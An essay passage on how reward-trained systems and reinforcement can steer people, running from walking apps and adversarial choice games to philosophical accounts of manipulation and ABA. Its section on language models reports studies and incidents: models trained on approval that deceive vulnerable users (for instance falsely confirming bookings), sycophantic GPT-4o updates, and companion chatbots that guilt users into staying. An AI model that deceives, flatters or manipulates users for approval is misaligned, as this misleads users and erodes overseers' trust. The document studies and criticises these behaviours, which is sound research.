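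After 50 tries of each prompt, there is about a one in ten chance that the less effective badge prompt has the better record by luck, which can mislead the program. Its random choices allow the mistake to be corrected, but at one message a day, the first 100 tries alone take more than three months. PEARL avoided this delay by learning from all its users together.

Now suppose the company changes the reward signal so that it is 1 whenever the user opens the app. She opens it after 20 per cent of walk prompts and 60 per cent of badge prompts. The rest of the code stays the same, but after the first 100 tries the program sends the badge prompt more often.

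| Reward signal | Prompt sent most often | Walks per 1,000 prompts | App openings per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks | "How about a ten-minute walk?" | 295 | 220 |
| App openings | "You have a new badge to collect" | 205 | 580 |

The user now walks nearly a third less often than she did under the first reward signal, but the company might not notice. If she would have taken 150 walks with no prompts, a trial comparing the badge program with no prompts would still show that the program increased walking.

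Health researchers often record both how people use a system and how they behave. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports that users opened 13.1 per cent of 1.12 million health messages, and that in one group those who got messages took 6 per cent more steps than those who didn't. A developer could train a system on either figure, or on users' satisfaction. Doherty (2024) tested an exercise app using people's ratings of each workout as the main outcome, according to PEARL's summary of earlier trials. People may give their best ratings to easy workouts, just as they may open an app most often for badges.

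### Paying people to change

Some addiction programmes use reinforcement in the strict sense. In contingency management, a patient takes regular drug tests and earns a voucher or a prize draw for each negative result. The voucher's value often rises with each consecutive negative test and returns to its starting level after a positive one. Trials support this approach particularly for addiction to cocaine and methamphetamine, for which doctors have few medicines. California's Medicaid programme pays patients up to $599 a year for tests that are negative for stimulants. Apps such as DynamiCare let patients film a saliva test at home and receive their rewards on a debit card.

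These programmes mostly follow a fixed schedule, so they need little AI except to check the test. The fixed schedule also helps the patient, who knows the target and the reward before she agrees. Prize draws are less predictable because they use a variable schedule, as slot machines do, but staff can still tell her the odds.

Researchers have tried similar payments for walking. *Adaptive Goals and Reinforcement Timing to Increase Physical Activity in Adults* (2022) describes a trial that compared immediate payments with delayed ones, and fixed step goals with goals adjusted by software. ASU News' *Study finds adaptability, rewards help increase physical activity* (2022) reports that adjusted goals and immediate rewards both helped.

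### Workers and pupils

In February 2026 Burger King was testing headsets in 500 American restaurants with an OpenAI-powered assistant called Patty. It tells staff how to make menu items and can detect when they say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", according to Fortune's *Burger King tests OpenAI powered headsets* (2026). The company said it wanted to "reinforce great hospitality", according to Grocery Gazette's *Burger King cooks up controversial AI chatbot to monitor ‘friendliness’ in stores*. Burger King planned to bring the wider system to all its American restaurants by the end of 2026.

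The employer chose the target and the software counts the words, so an employee who patiently helps a confused customer adds nothing to the count unless she also says "please". None of these reports describes a reward, so the consequence depends on what a manager does with the count. According to *Burger King's New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness*, Burger King told eWeek that the feature was for coaching and that managers would see combined figures rather than grades for individuals. Combined figures make it harder to punish one person, but a manager with a low figure can still press the whole shift to say the words more often.

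Cameras in delivery vans affect pay more directly. Amazon's contractors use AI cameras that detect speeding, phone use and missed stop signs, and the results can affect bonuses. Safer driving benefits the driver and everyone else on the road. But in 2021 drivers told the news site Motherboard that the cameras had penalised them when another car cut in front of them. They couldn't have avoided those penalties by driving better, so the penalties taught them nothing useful.

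Schools have tried to measure attention too. In 2019 a primary school in the Chinese province of Zhejiang tested headbands from the company BrainCo, which used the electrical activity of pupils' brains to estimate how well they were concentrating. A light on the headband showed the teacher who was paying attention, and parents received the scores. One pupil told the Wall Street Journal about being punished at home for low scores. The school chose concentration as the target and the company supplied the measurement, but neither controlled the consequences that a parent might add. The local authorities suspended the headbands after a public outcry.

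## How far can a machine steer people by controlling their rewards?

In laboratory games, a program that controls only the timing of small rewards can get people to pick a target option over an equally rewarded alternative about 70 per cent of the time. Outside such games, the measured effects are mostly smaller, and researchers have rarely checked how long they last.

### Twenty-five rewards for each square

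Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built one of these programs, which they call an adversary. A volunteer repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and a smiley or sad face showed whether she had earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary assigned a reward to the left square, the right square, both or neither. Its goal was to make her choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

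The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over 100 choices, so it could not reward the target every time. A person choosing at random would earn the same from each square on average.

The adversary needed far more practice than human volunteers could provide, so the researchers first built a simulated player from a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. They trained it on the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary, until it could predict how likely a person was to pick each square next. The network could be small; the version for this game had ten units in its recurrent layer, according to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. The adversary then played against the simulated player and received its own reward whenever that player chose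 the target.

When 157 new people played against the trained adversary, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time on average. The simulated player had chosen it 76 per cent of the time.

Dezfouli and colleagues used further simulations to see how the adversary did this. In one, it rewarded the target steadily at first and then only occasionally, which saved rewards for later without much weakening the player's habit of choosing it. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. If the player did switch, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

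Suppose a woman chooses the left square 70 times and finds 19 of its 25 rewards, then chooses the right square 30 times and finds 6 of its 25. She has found a reward on 27 per cent of her left choices and only 20 per cent of her right choices, so favouring left seems sensible to her, and she never sees the 19 rewards she missed on the right.

The researchers tried the same method on two other games. In one, people had to press a key for most shapes and hold back for a rare one. An adversary that controlled only the order of the shapes, and had no information about the individual player, slightly raised the average number of mistakes, from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 turns.

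In the other game, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them with a partner. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible gave back a lot in the early rounds, then much less, and nothing in the last. A second adversary differed only in its objective, which was to make the two players' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap between them.

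These players were online workers with little money at stake. The researchers recorded their choices only during the game and did not test whether their preference for the target lasted. The adversary also needed a good model of the person. In simulations, an adversary trained on human choices reached only 55 per cent against a standard learning algorithm, and one trained on that algorithm reached 58 per cent against the simulated human.

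### A competition to bias people's choices

The two-squares game came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) had announced a year earlier in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The competition was meant to test whether entrants could bias people's choices more by using mathematical models of learning than by using rules of thumb from psychology. Entrants had to place 25 rewards on each option over 100 choices. They could submit a fixed schedule or a program that adapted to each player's choices.

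Dan and Loewenstein first ran simulations with an artificial player that estimates the value of each option from its past rewards, much as a walking app does for each message. They compared schedules built for that player with schedules built for a different model of learning.

| Type of schedule | Target choices when the model was right | Target choices when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 64% | 53% |
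| Adapted after each choice | 70% | 52% |

A simple rule that put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end achieved 55 per cent, slightly better than a wrong model did.

The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. The winner was RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They based it on a guess that people like to find a pattern and keep it going, rather than on a mathematical model of learning. The program first rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, before making the rewards more frequent again. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until she came back. The other option's rewards mostly appeared while she was busy confirming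 the pattern, or at the very end.

The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. The standardised effect was 1.16, large by the usual rule of thumb. *Behind RaCaS*, the winners' account, reports roughly 64 per cent for their best fixed schedule, so adapting to the player seems to have helped.

The players tried to earn as much as they could, but on average they earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest. At a cent per reward, sticking to the pattern cost the rest about three cents. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues can't say whether people liked being able to predict the rewards, felt in control of them, or disliked uncertainty.

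They contrast their result with a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. After correction for unpublished studies, the average effect of a nudge was only 0.04. The effect in the game was much larger, but the game made steering unusually easy. RaCaS had 100 chances to influence each player and could adjust after every one. The players also had no other reason to prefer one option, whereas a person deciding what to eat or whom to vote for usually has several. A commercial app can also adjust as it goes, often over thousands of chances, but its users usually have other reasons for what they choose.

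### Likes, posts and outrage

Likes may reinforce posting on social media. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) looked for this effect in more than a million posts by about 4,000 people. Half of them used Instagram, and the rest used forums on men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

The researchers borrowed their prediction from animal experiments. A rat that gets food often for pressing a lever presses it faster, because it misses more food when it pauses. By the same reasoning, people whose posts have been earning many likes should wait less before posting again. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18 per cent (roughly eight hours) shorter when a user's recent rate of likes was high. On the forums it was 8 to 18 per cent shorter. People differed a good deal, though, and one of the four groups the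 researchers identified hardly responded to likes.

Likes may not have caused these differences. A holiday, for example, might lead someone to take better pictures, which earn more likes, and also to post more often. So Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. The researchers controlled the number of likes, which supposedly came from other users. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when each post earned up to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19. This is reasonable evidence that likes speed up posting within one session, but the experiment was too short to test whether they keep people posting for years.

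Feedback may also affect what people say. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) used software to classify 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users as expressing moral outrage or not. Users whose outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual one day expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day they tweeted. The effect is small, though it could add up over months. It was weaker among people whose networks were politically extreme, perhaps because they had already learned from their networks that outrage was normal.

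Brady and colleagues acknowledge that the Twitter data can't establish cause, so they ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants repeatedly chose between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and when outraged tweets earned more likes, they gradually chose them more often. But the researchers had told participants to collect as many likes as possible and given them an incentive to do it. The experiments show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not how hard they would try to get that reward if nobody asked them to. The experiments also measured what people posted, which may differ from how angry they felt.

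The likes on Instagram and Twitter came from other people, so neither study showed a machine training its users. Ranking software influences likes indirectly, by controlling how many people see a post, which limits how many can like it. Brady and colleagues argue that a company could increase outrage this way without meaning to, because outrage attracts attention and the company earns money from it.

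One very large experiment suggests that changing how a feed ranks posts does not quickly change people's politics. During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms than people who kept the usual ranking, but the two groups did not differ significantly in political polarisation.

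### Steering towards a target that nobody chose

Researchers gave the adversary in the two-squares game a target, but a system can also steer people when its designers only wanted satisfied users. If it is rewarded for approval or engagement, it can increase either one by giving people what they like or by changing what they like.

A hypothetical video app shows a user one video on each of two evenings and tries to get the highest total rating from her. She rates videos out of ten and gives gardening videos a 6. She would give a first conspiracy video a 3, but watching it would draw her in, and she would give a second a 10.

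| What the app shows | First evening | Second evening | Total | Total by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening both times | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Conspiracy both times | 3 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

An app that maximises only the next rating shows gardening. An app that maximises the total across both evenings trades a bad first rating for a better second one. Nobody has programmed it to make her believe in conspiracies, and it needs no concept of a conspiracy to do so.

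Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem formally. In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, one fixed function R scores every outcome. They replace it with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. A recommender that maximises clicks is then roughly maximising

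R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …

where the person scores each step according to her state of mind at that step. In their own example, a man called Bob dislikes conspiracy content at first, so influencing him costs 100 points. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each exposure earns 100. Over any period longer than two steps, the system scores highest by influencing him every time.

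The obvious remedy, judging everything by the person's original tastes (the last column of the table), can preserve harmful tastes. The app would keep showing gardening, but if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when he signed up, it would keep showing him conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that followed his initial preferences would encourage those thoughts and might stop him from outgrowing them.

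"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, such as those of the person at the start or the person at each moment. Each one either permitted influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many situations. Reward values alone can't determine whether influence is objectionable. If the conspiracy videos in the table were replaced with piano lessons that a girl hates at first and then loves, most people would be glad that someone had pushed her through the first one. Parents who consent to applied behaviour analysis (ABA) have the same difficulty in relying on their child's later approval.

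Limiting how far ahead a system plans offers some protection against manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a recommender can't get anyone addicted in a single step, but may manage it over many. They also stress that a system with an incentive to influence people won't necessarily do so, because it may have too little data or training to discover how. Short horizons also have drawbacks. HeartSteps looked further ahead to avoid wearing users out with prompts, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues found that a shorter horizon can create different incentives to influence people.

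### Language models trained on approval

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether language models would find such strategies. They trained models to win approval from users simulated by other language models, in settings that included therapy and travel booking. The models learned to deceive users when this earned better feedback, for example by claiming that a failed booking had gone through. In one version, only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics. The models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

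That result should worry anyone who tests products by averages, because a problem confined to one user in fifty barely changes the average. The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour with added safety training and by using another model to filter out bad examples. This sometimes helped and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Since all the users were simulated, the experiment shows what a model can learn from approval but not how many real people it would fool. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study.

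A milder version of the problem appeared in public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI later said that several changes had probably combined to cause this, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. By this account, users had been rewarding flattery, though the company had not chosen it as a target.

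In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her own value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but users tended to rate conversations higher when the potential for such harm was greater. This is a correlation, and the researchers could not follow users to learn what happened to them. Still, developers have reason to be careful with ratings, because training on them could make such conversations more common.

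### What flattery does to people

Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants to test how such sycophancy affects users. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

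The experiment assigned the chatbots at random, so the sycophancy very probably caused these differences. But participants answered straight after the conversation, and some may have apologised later anyway.

In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme political views and more certainty about them. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased.

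The researchers also separated two things a sycophantic chatbot does, which are validating the user and supplying facts that support her side of the argument. In these experiments, people enjoyed the conversation because of the validation, but their opinions moved because of the one-sided facts. Praise may bring someone back to the chatbot, but reinforcement therefore explains only part of its influence.

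### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and their makers usually earn more when people keep talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot responded with an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. It might say the user was leaving too soon, hint at something they would miss, or act as though they needed its permission to go. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, never did this, so companies can evidently build companions without these tactics.

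The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactic increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. The figure is so high partly because most people who say goodbye to an ordinary chatbot send almost nothing afterwards. The extra activity lasted for minutes at most, and people stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some of the tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that counts only minutes of use could be driving its customers away.

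A behaviour analyst might suspect negative reinforcement here. If the chatbot's pleading makes a user feel guilty and replying relieves the guilt, she may reply more readily next time, much as the Washington boy's parents probably learned to answer his chanting. But these experiments tested only one goodbye per person, so they can't show whether anyone learned to keep replying.

### A month of conversations

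Two longer trials had less dramatic results. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

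Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing what companion apps do. In trials with 3,532 people, they adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Some participants talked to it regularly for a month. The relationship-seeking versions were more appealing at first, but their appeal declined over the weeks, while signs of attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future grew. A moderately relationship-seeking model had the strongest effects. The month of conversations had no measurable benefit for mental or social health.

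*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a survey of recent studies, describes emotional support and reduced stress, but also dependency and inappropriate attachment. Kirk found in trials that people can want more of a chatbot while enjoying it less.

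## When does reinforcing someone's behaviour become manipulation?

A manager who thanks an employee for a clear report may get a clearer one next time. This is reinforcement, but few people would call it manipulation. A companion app that sends pleading messages to a lonely man whenever he says goodbye may also be using reinforcement, and many people would call that manipulative. In *Manipulation in Politics*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (2021) begins by describing manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. That could describe the manager as well as the app, so a definition needs more.

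Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but they have not agreed on how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including nagging, guilt trips, exaggerating the advantages of a choice and making someone doubt their own judgement. A good definition should include most of these tactics but exclude the manager's thanks.

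### Four accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The two-squares game fits this definition because players saw every smiley face but didn't know that a program was rationing them. A father who puts a sticker chart on the fridge doesn't fit it, since his daughter knows the rule and what he wants from her. But people also count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even though both are obvious.

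An influence can also be partly hidden. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) lists three things a person may not notice: the attempt to influence her, how it works, and what it does to her decisions or beliefs. Someone who sees a make-up advertisement knows that the seller wants her money, but she may not know that software chose the slogan because it predicted she was an extrovert. A walking app can be covert in the same way, because a user who reads every message may not know that the app has tested which ones get her moving.

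Hidden influence isn't always objectionable. Bermúdez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a car signalled its energy use through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. People drove more economically, including those who reported not noticing the vibrations. A driver who had agreed to this in advance would have little reason to object.

Noggle's own view is that manipulators try to get people to make mistakes. He first described manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that are faulty by the manipulator's own standards. A salesman does this if he makes a customer more afraid of burglars than he thinks she should be. Other philosophers described manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as sulking until a friend gives in. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle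 tries to combine the two by arguing that pressure often leads to a different kind of mistake, in which a person acts against her own better judgement.

This account works well for guilt trips but is too lenient on sincere people. A therapist who believes that a boy should keep his hands still is not trying to make him go wrong by her own standards, so on this account she isn't tricking him, however mistaken she is. The account is even harder to apply to software, because a program that only updates a few averages has no standards for what people ought to believe.

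In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk writes that the trickery account "fails where it matters most". He defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person a reason to do it. On his account, manipulation can involve deception but doesn't have to.

Klenk's account suits software much better. A walking app trained on steps sends whichever message produces steps, whether or not it contains anything true about walking. But by this account, nearly every system trained on a reward signal would be manipulative, including HeartSteps. One way to avoid this conclusion is to consider the people who wrote the messages. If they included only messages that give users a good reason to walk, the app can choose any of them without misleading anyone.

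*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al.) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might include, and problems with each. It does not give a single definition.

| Feature | When it is present | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Changing the person increases the system's reward in training | A system may never act on the incentive, or may manipulate someone by chance without one |
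| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will serve an objective | Researchers disagree about how to measure this |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | It is unclear how much she has to know |
| Harm | She would have been better off without the influence | People disagree about what counts as harm, and about what would otherwise have happened |

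Leaving a feature out of the definition also causes problems. If intent weren't required, a system that covertly harms someone while trying options at random would count as manipulating them, although it might never do so again. If harm weren't required, a tutor that arranges maths exercises so that pupils learn more could count as manipulative, even if the pupils had asked for that.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she does not. "Coercion" is too strong a word for some of these cases. A woman who gives in to her brother's nagging knows what he is doing and never agreed to it, but she could have kept saying no.

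### What a sticker chart leaves out

Suppose a five-year-old gets a sticker each time she brushes her teeth. Her father hides nothing and tells her no lies, but she learns nothing about teeth from the sticker. If he explained that brushing prevents toothache, he would be giving her a reason to brush. With the sticker, she brushes because she wants the sticker, and the same reward would work just as well to get her to hop on one leg.

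A reinforcer can change someone's behaviour without being their reason for acting. Behaviour analysts find reinforcement useful partly because of this, since a child who can't follow an explanation can still learn to use a toilet. The Washington boy's parents may never have thought "if I answer, the shrieking will stop", but the relief could still have made them quicker to answer.

Some philosophers therefore group conditioning with hypnosis and subliminal advertising as influences that bypass a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Eric Cave's theory, which counts "crude behavioral conditioning" as manipulative, but adds that people almost certainly wildly exaggerate the power of such methods. The girl with the chart can think about the offer and decide that a sticker isn't worth getting out of bed for. In that respect the sticker is like a wage. A wage gives a cleaner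 no reason to care about floors, but she can still decide whether the job is worth it.

The accounts give different answers about cases like these.

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery or pressure | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker chart for brushing teeth | No | No | Only if the father never cares whether she understands why |
| "Quiet hands" lesson that continues until the boy gives in | No | Pressure | Yes, unless the teacher shows him a reason |
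| Two-squares game | Yes | Trickery, by the designers | Yes |
| Companion app that makes a user feel guilty for leaving | Partly | Pressure | Yes |

The sticker chart is the easiest case to defend because the father can explain, as his daughter gets older, that brushing helps prevent toothache, and he can stop giving stickers once she brushes by habit. If he used a chart to stop her flapping her hands, he could be just as open about it, but he would struggle to find a reason that she ought to accept.

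### Skinner's challenge and Rogers's answer

B. F. Skinner thought people worried too much about whether control was wrong in itself. On 4 September 1956 he debated the psychotherapist Carl Rogers at the American Psychological Association's meeting in Chicago. The journal *Science* published the exchange that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (Rogers and Skinner, 1956).

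Skinner argued, as Dooley recounts in *Kuhn and Psychology*, that people condemn coercion and compulsion but accept persuasion and inducement, although all four are forms of control. He thought people tolerate persuasion and inducement because they are weaker or less conspicuous, and so preserve an illusion of choice. "All men control and are controlled," Skinner said. On this view, people can choose between better and worse kinds of control but cannot choose to be free of it. He expected master-slave relationships and despotic rule to be among the first forms of control to disappear once a science of behaviour guided the design of societies.

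Skinner also disliked the question of who would do the controlling. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from *Cumulative Record*, he suggested asking instead which contingencies make people behave like tyrants and which make them behave with good will. That question is useful for examining a clinic that bills by the hour or a company that earns money from each minute of use.

Rogers accepted that psychologists could control people. In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, a paper for educators, he listed many things psychologists already knew how to bring about, from conformity to hallucinations. He wrote that teachers would soon be able to produce "passive followers or independent citizens" and would have to decide which they wanted. He cited an experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which a plainly wrong majority strongly influenced about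 a third of people's answers. Some people hardly gave way, and Rogers thought they resembled people who had grown up in democratic homes or had accepting teachers.

According to Dooley, Rogers's answer to Skinner had two parts. The first was that science cannot determine what purposes it should serve. Research on behaviour can compare methods of control, but it cannot establish whether anyone should use them. The second part drew on therapy. Rogers reported that clients became submissive and rigid when the therapist controlled them, and more open and creative when the therapist refused to. He insisted that "we cannot profitably deny our subjective life", including the experience of making a responsible choice.

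Skinner replied that when a therapist gives up control, it passes to other forces in the client's world, not to a "self". He added that even a pigeon could learn some self-control. Dooley concludes that the two men talked past each other because each judged the other's evidence by his own idea of what psychology was.

Skinner was right that doing nothing also shapes behaviour. If nobody teaches a boy to ask for water, people still influence what he does by ignoring him or guessing what he wants. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 11*, when Rogers described therapy as offering help rather than control, Skinner answered that "one cannot help a person" without arranging an environment that controls her.

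Some influence on people's behaviour is unavoidable, but that does not make every kind of control equally acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door to make him late. In the same way, a company is not entitled to plan more influence over people just because they already have to live with some that is unplanned.

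Rogers's distinction also holds without his belief in free choice. Training can increase or reduce a person's ability to affect what others do to her. A girl who learns to say "stop" has gained a behaviour that changes how adults treat her, even if she was taught it with praise and stickers. Skinner could have accepted this distinction, because an observer can record whether the adults stop.

### Six tests from the ABA dispute

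The arguments over ABA suggest six questions to ask about anyone who reinforces another person's behaviour. Each is useful, and each has exceptions.

Reinforcing a behaviour seems less manipulative when the person endorses that behaviour. The teenager who wanted to tolerate pizza at parties chose his own goal, so hardly anyone objects to his case. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and ask after a change whether they approve of it. But reinforcement can produce approval. A man who despised gadgets and now asks for his talking companion every morning endorses it, but he may do so because of the rewards it gave him. Asking people before the rewards start, and again after a break from them, gives better evidence than asking while the rewards continue. A child's lack of endorsement isn't always decisive either, because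 a boy who runs into the road still has to learn to use the crossing.

Refusal matters because a graph can't show why someone stopped refusing. The two teachers' records of "touch the cup", for example, are identical. If saying "no" works, a person can correct other people's mistakes about what is good for her. Refusals can be overridden in emergencies and for a few medical procedures. Freedom to refuse is also not enough on its own. Anyone can walk away from a slot machine, but its makers still designed it to keep people playing.

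The strongest complaint about "quiet hands" lessons, which teach autistic children not to flap, is that they make other people comfortable at the child's expense. Learning to ask for water mostly serves the child. Asking whom a change serves therefore distinguishes these two lessons well. But parents are right to teach a boy not to bite his sister, even though that change is for her benefit. Her safety justifies the lesson in a way that a stranger's dislike of flapping does not. Masking autistic traits in front of the police is harder to classify, because it protects the person from harm that other people's prejudice would cause.

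If someone gains money or convenience from reinforcing a behaviour, that is a reason to check more carefully for manipulation, but it doesn't prove it. Clinics that bill by the hour and apps that sell advertising both profit from keeping people longer. A dentist also profits from treating toothache, and that doesn't make the treatment manipulative. People can also do harm without earning anything, as Kraig's parents did when they rewarded him for "masculine" play.

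Someone who uses a method on many people and never checks whether it hurts them is careless in much the sense that concerns Klenk. Most reports on early autism interventions didn't mention adverse events, so a worried parent could not have taken reassurance from them. A father with a sticker chart doesn't need a formal system for recording adverse events. Checking for harm counts in someone's favour only if finding it would make them stop or change course. A confidence trickster may watch his victim's distress closely so that he can adjust his story.

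The last and least reliable of the six tests is whether the behaviour continues when the rewards fade. The Washington boy began doing jigsaw puzzles by himself in play, which suggests that he had come to enjoy them. If a woman stops walking the week her app stops sending badges, she may never have found a reason of her own to walk. But most people would stop going to work if their employer stopped paying them, and that does not make employment manipulation. A behaviour can also last for bad reasons. Some autistic adults mask for decades after the last lesson. Intermittent rewards, like those of a slot machine, can also make behaviour persist, so judging a method only by how long its effects last might favour them.

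### One coaching app in four versions

Suppose an app listens to conversations through an earpiece and counts how often the wearer asks the other person a question. It plays a soft chime after each question. In the evening, it gives her a score and a short summary of how her conversations went, and offers to practise with her.

In the first version, an autistic woman of 34 buys the app because she wants to get to know her colleagues at lunch. She chose the target, can change it and can take out the earpiece when she is tired. The chime is reinforcement if it makes her ask more questions, but it does not seem to manipulate anyone. The app could still harm her, and it would report a good week even if monitoring herself sent her home exhausted every day.

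In the second version, a mother buys the app for her nine-year-old son, who talks a great deal about trains. He earns 20 minutes of video games for ten questions a day. If he has been asking her how to make friends, the app may help him with something he wants. If she mainly wants his grandmother to stop complaining, it serves the grandmother. He can take out the earpiece, but then he gets no games. He may also stop mentioning trains, and the app could not record that as a loss.

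In the third version, a hotel gives the app to its reception staff and pays a bonus to those who ask each guest two questions. The staff know the target and what the hotel gains. A receptionist who hates small talk can refuse only by giving up the bonus and perhaps annoying her manager. That may be unfair, and it could become coercive if she can't afford to lose the money. It is less clearly manipulative, because the hotel isn't misleading her. She will probably stop asking the questions when her shift ends, and nobody needs her to continue.

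In the fourth version, the 34-year-old woman has the same app and the same goal, but the company has changed the reward signal to minutes of use. She practises for 10 minutes after an accurate summary of a pleasant lunch, but worries and practises for 25 after a summary that describes her colleague as slightly bored. The app chooses summaries by the same rule that the walking program used for its prompts, so it soon describes her colleagues as bored on 95 per cent of evenings. She practises for an average of about 24 minutes a day, compared with about 11 if the app had favoured accurate summaries to the same degree.

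| Test | Autistic adult chose it | Parent chose it | Employer chose it | Company maximises use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the wearer endorse the target? | Yes | Only if he wants it too | Partly, for the bonus | She endorses the questions but doesn't know about the minutes |
| Can the wearer refuse? | Yes | Yes, but he loses games | Yes, but she loses money | Yes, though the app learns what brings her back |
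| Whom does the change serve? | Mostly her | Him or his relatives | Mostly guests and the hotel | Less and less her |
| Who gains? | She does, and the company earns a fee | The parent, and perhaps the boy | The hotel | The company |
| Does anyone look for harm? | Only she does | His mother might | Not unless staff complain | No |
| Does it last without rewards? | Probably, if she enjoys the lunches | Perhaps, but possibly as masking | It doesn't need to | The company has no reason to find out |

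### Where the tests conflict

The fourth version is the most manipulative, yet it does fairly well on the first two tests, since the woman endorses the goal on her screen and can delete the app. The tests allow this because they come from ABA, where a therapist normally writes the target into a plan. ABA's critics usually know what the therapist wants and object to it. The redesigned app has a second target that the woman has never seen.

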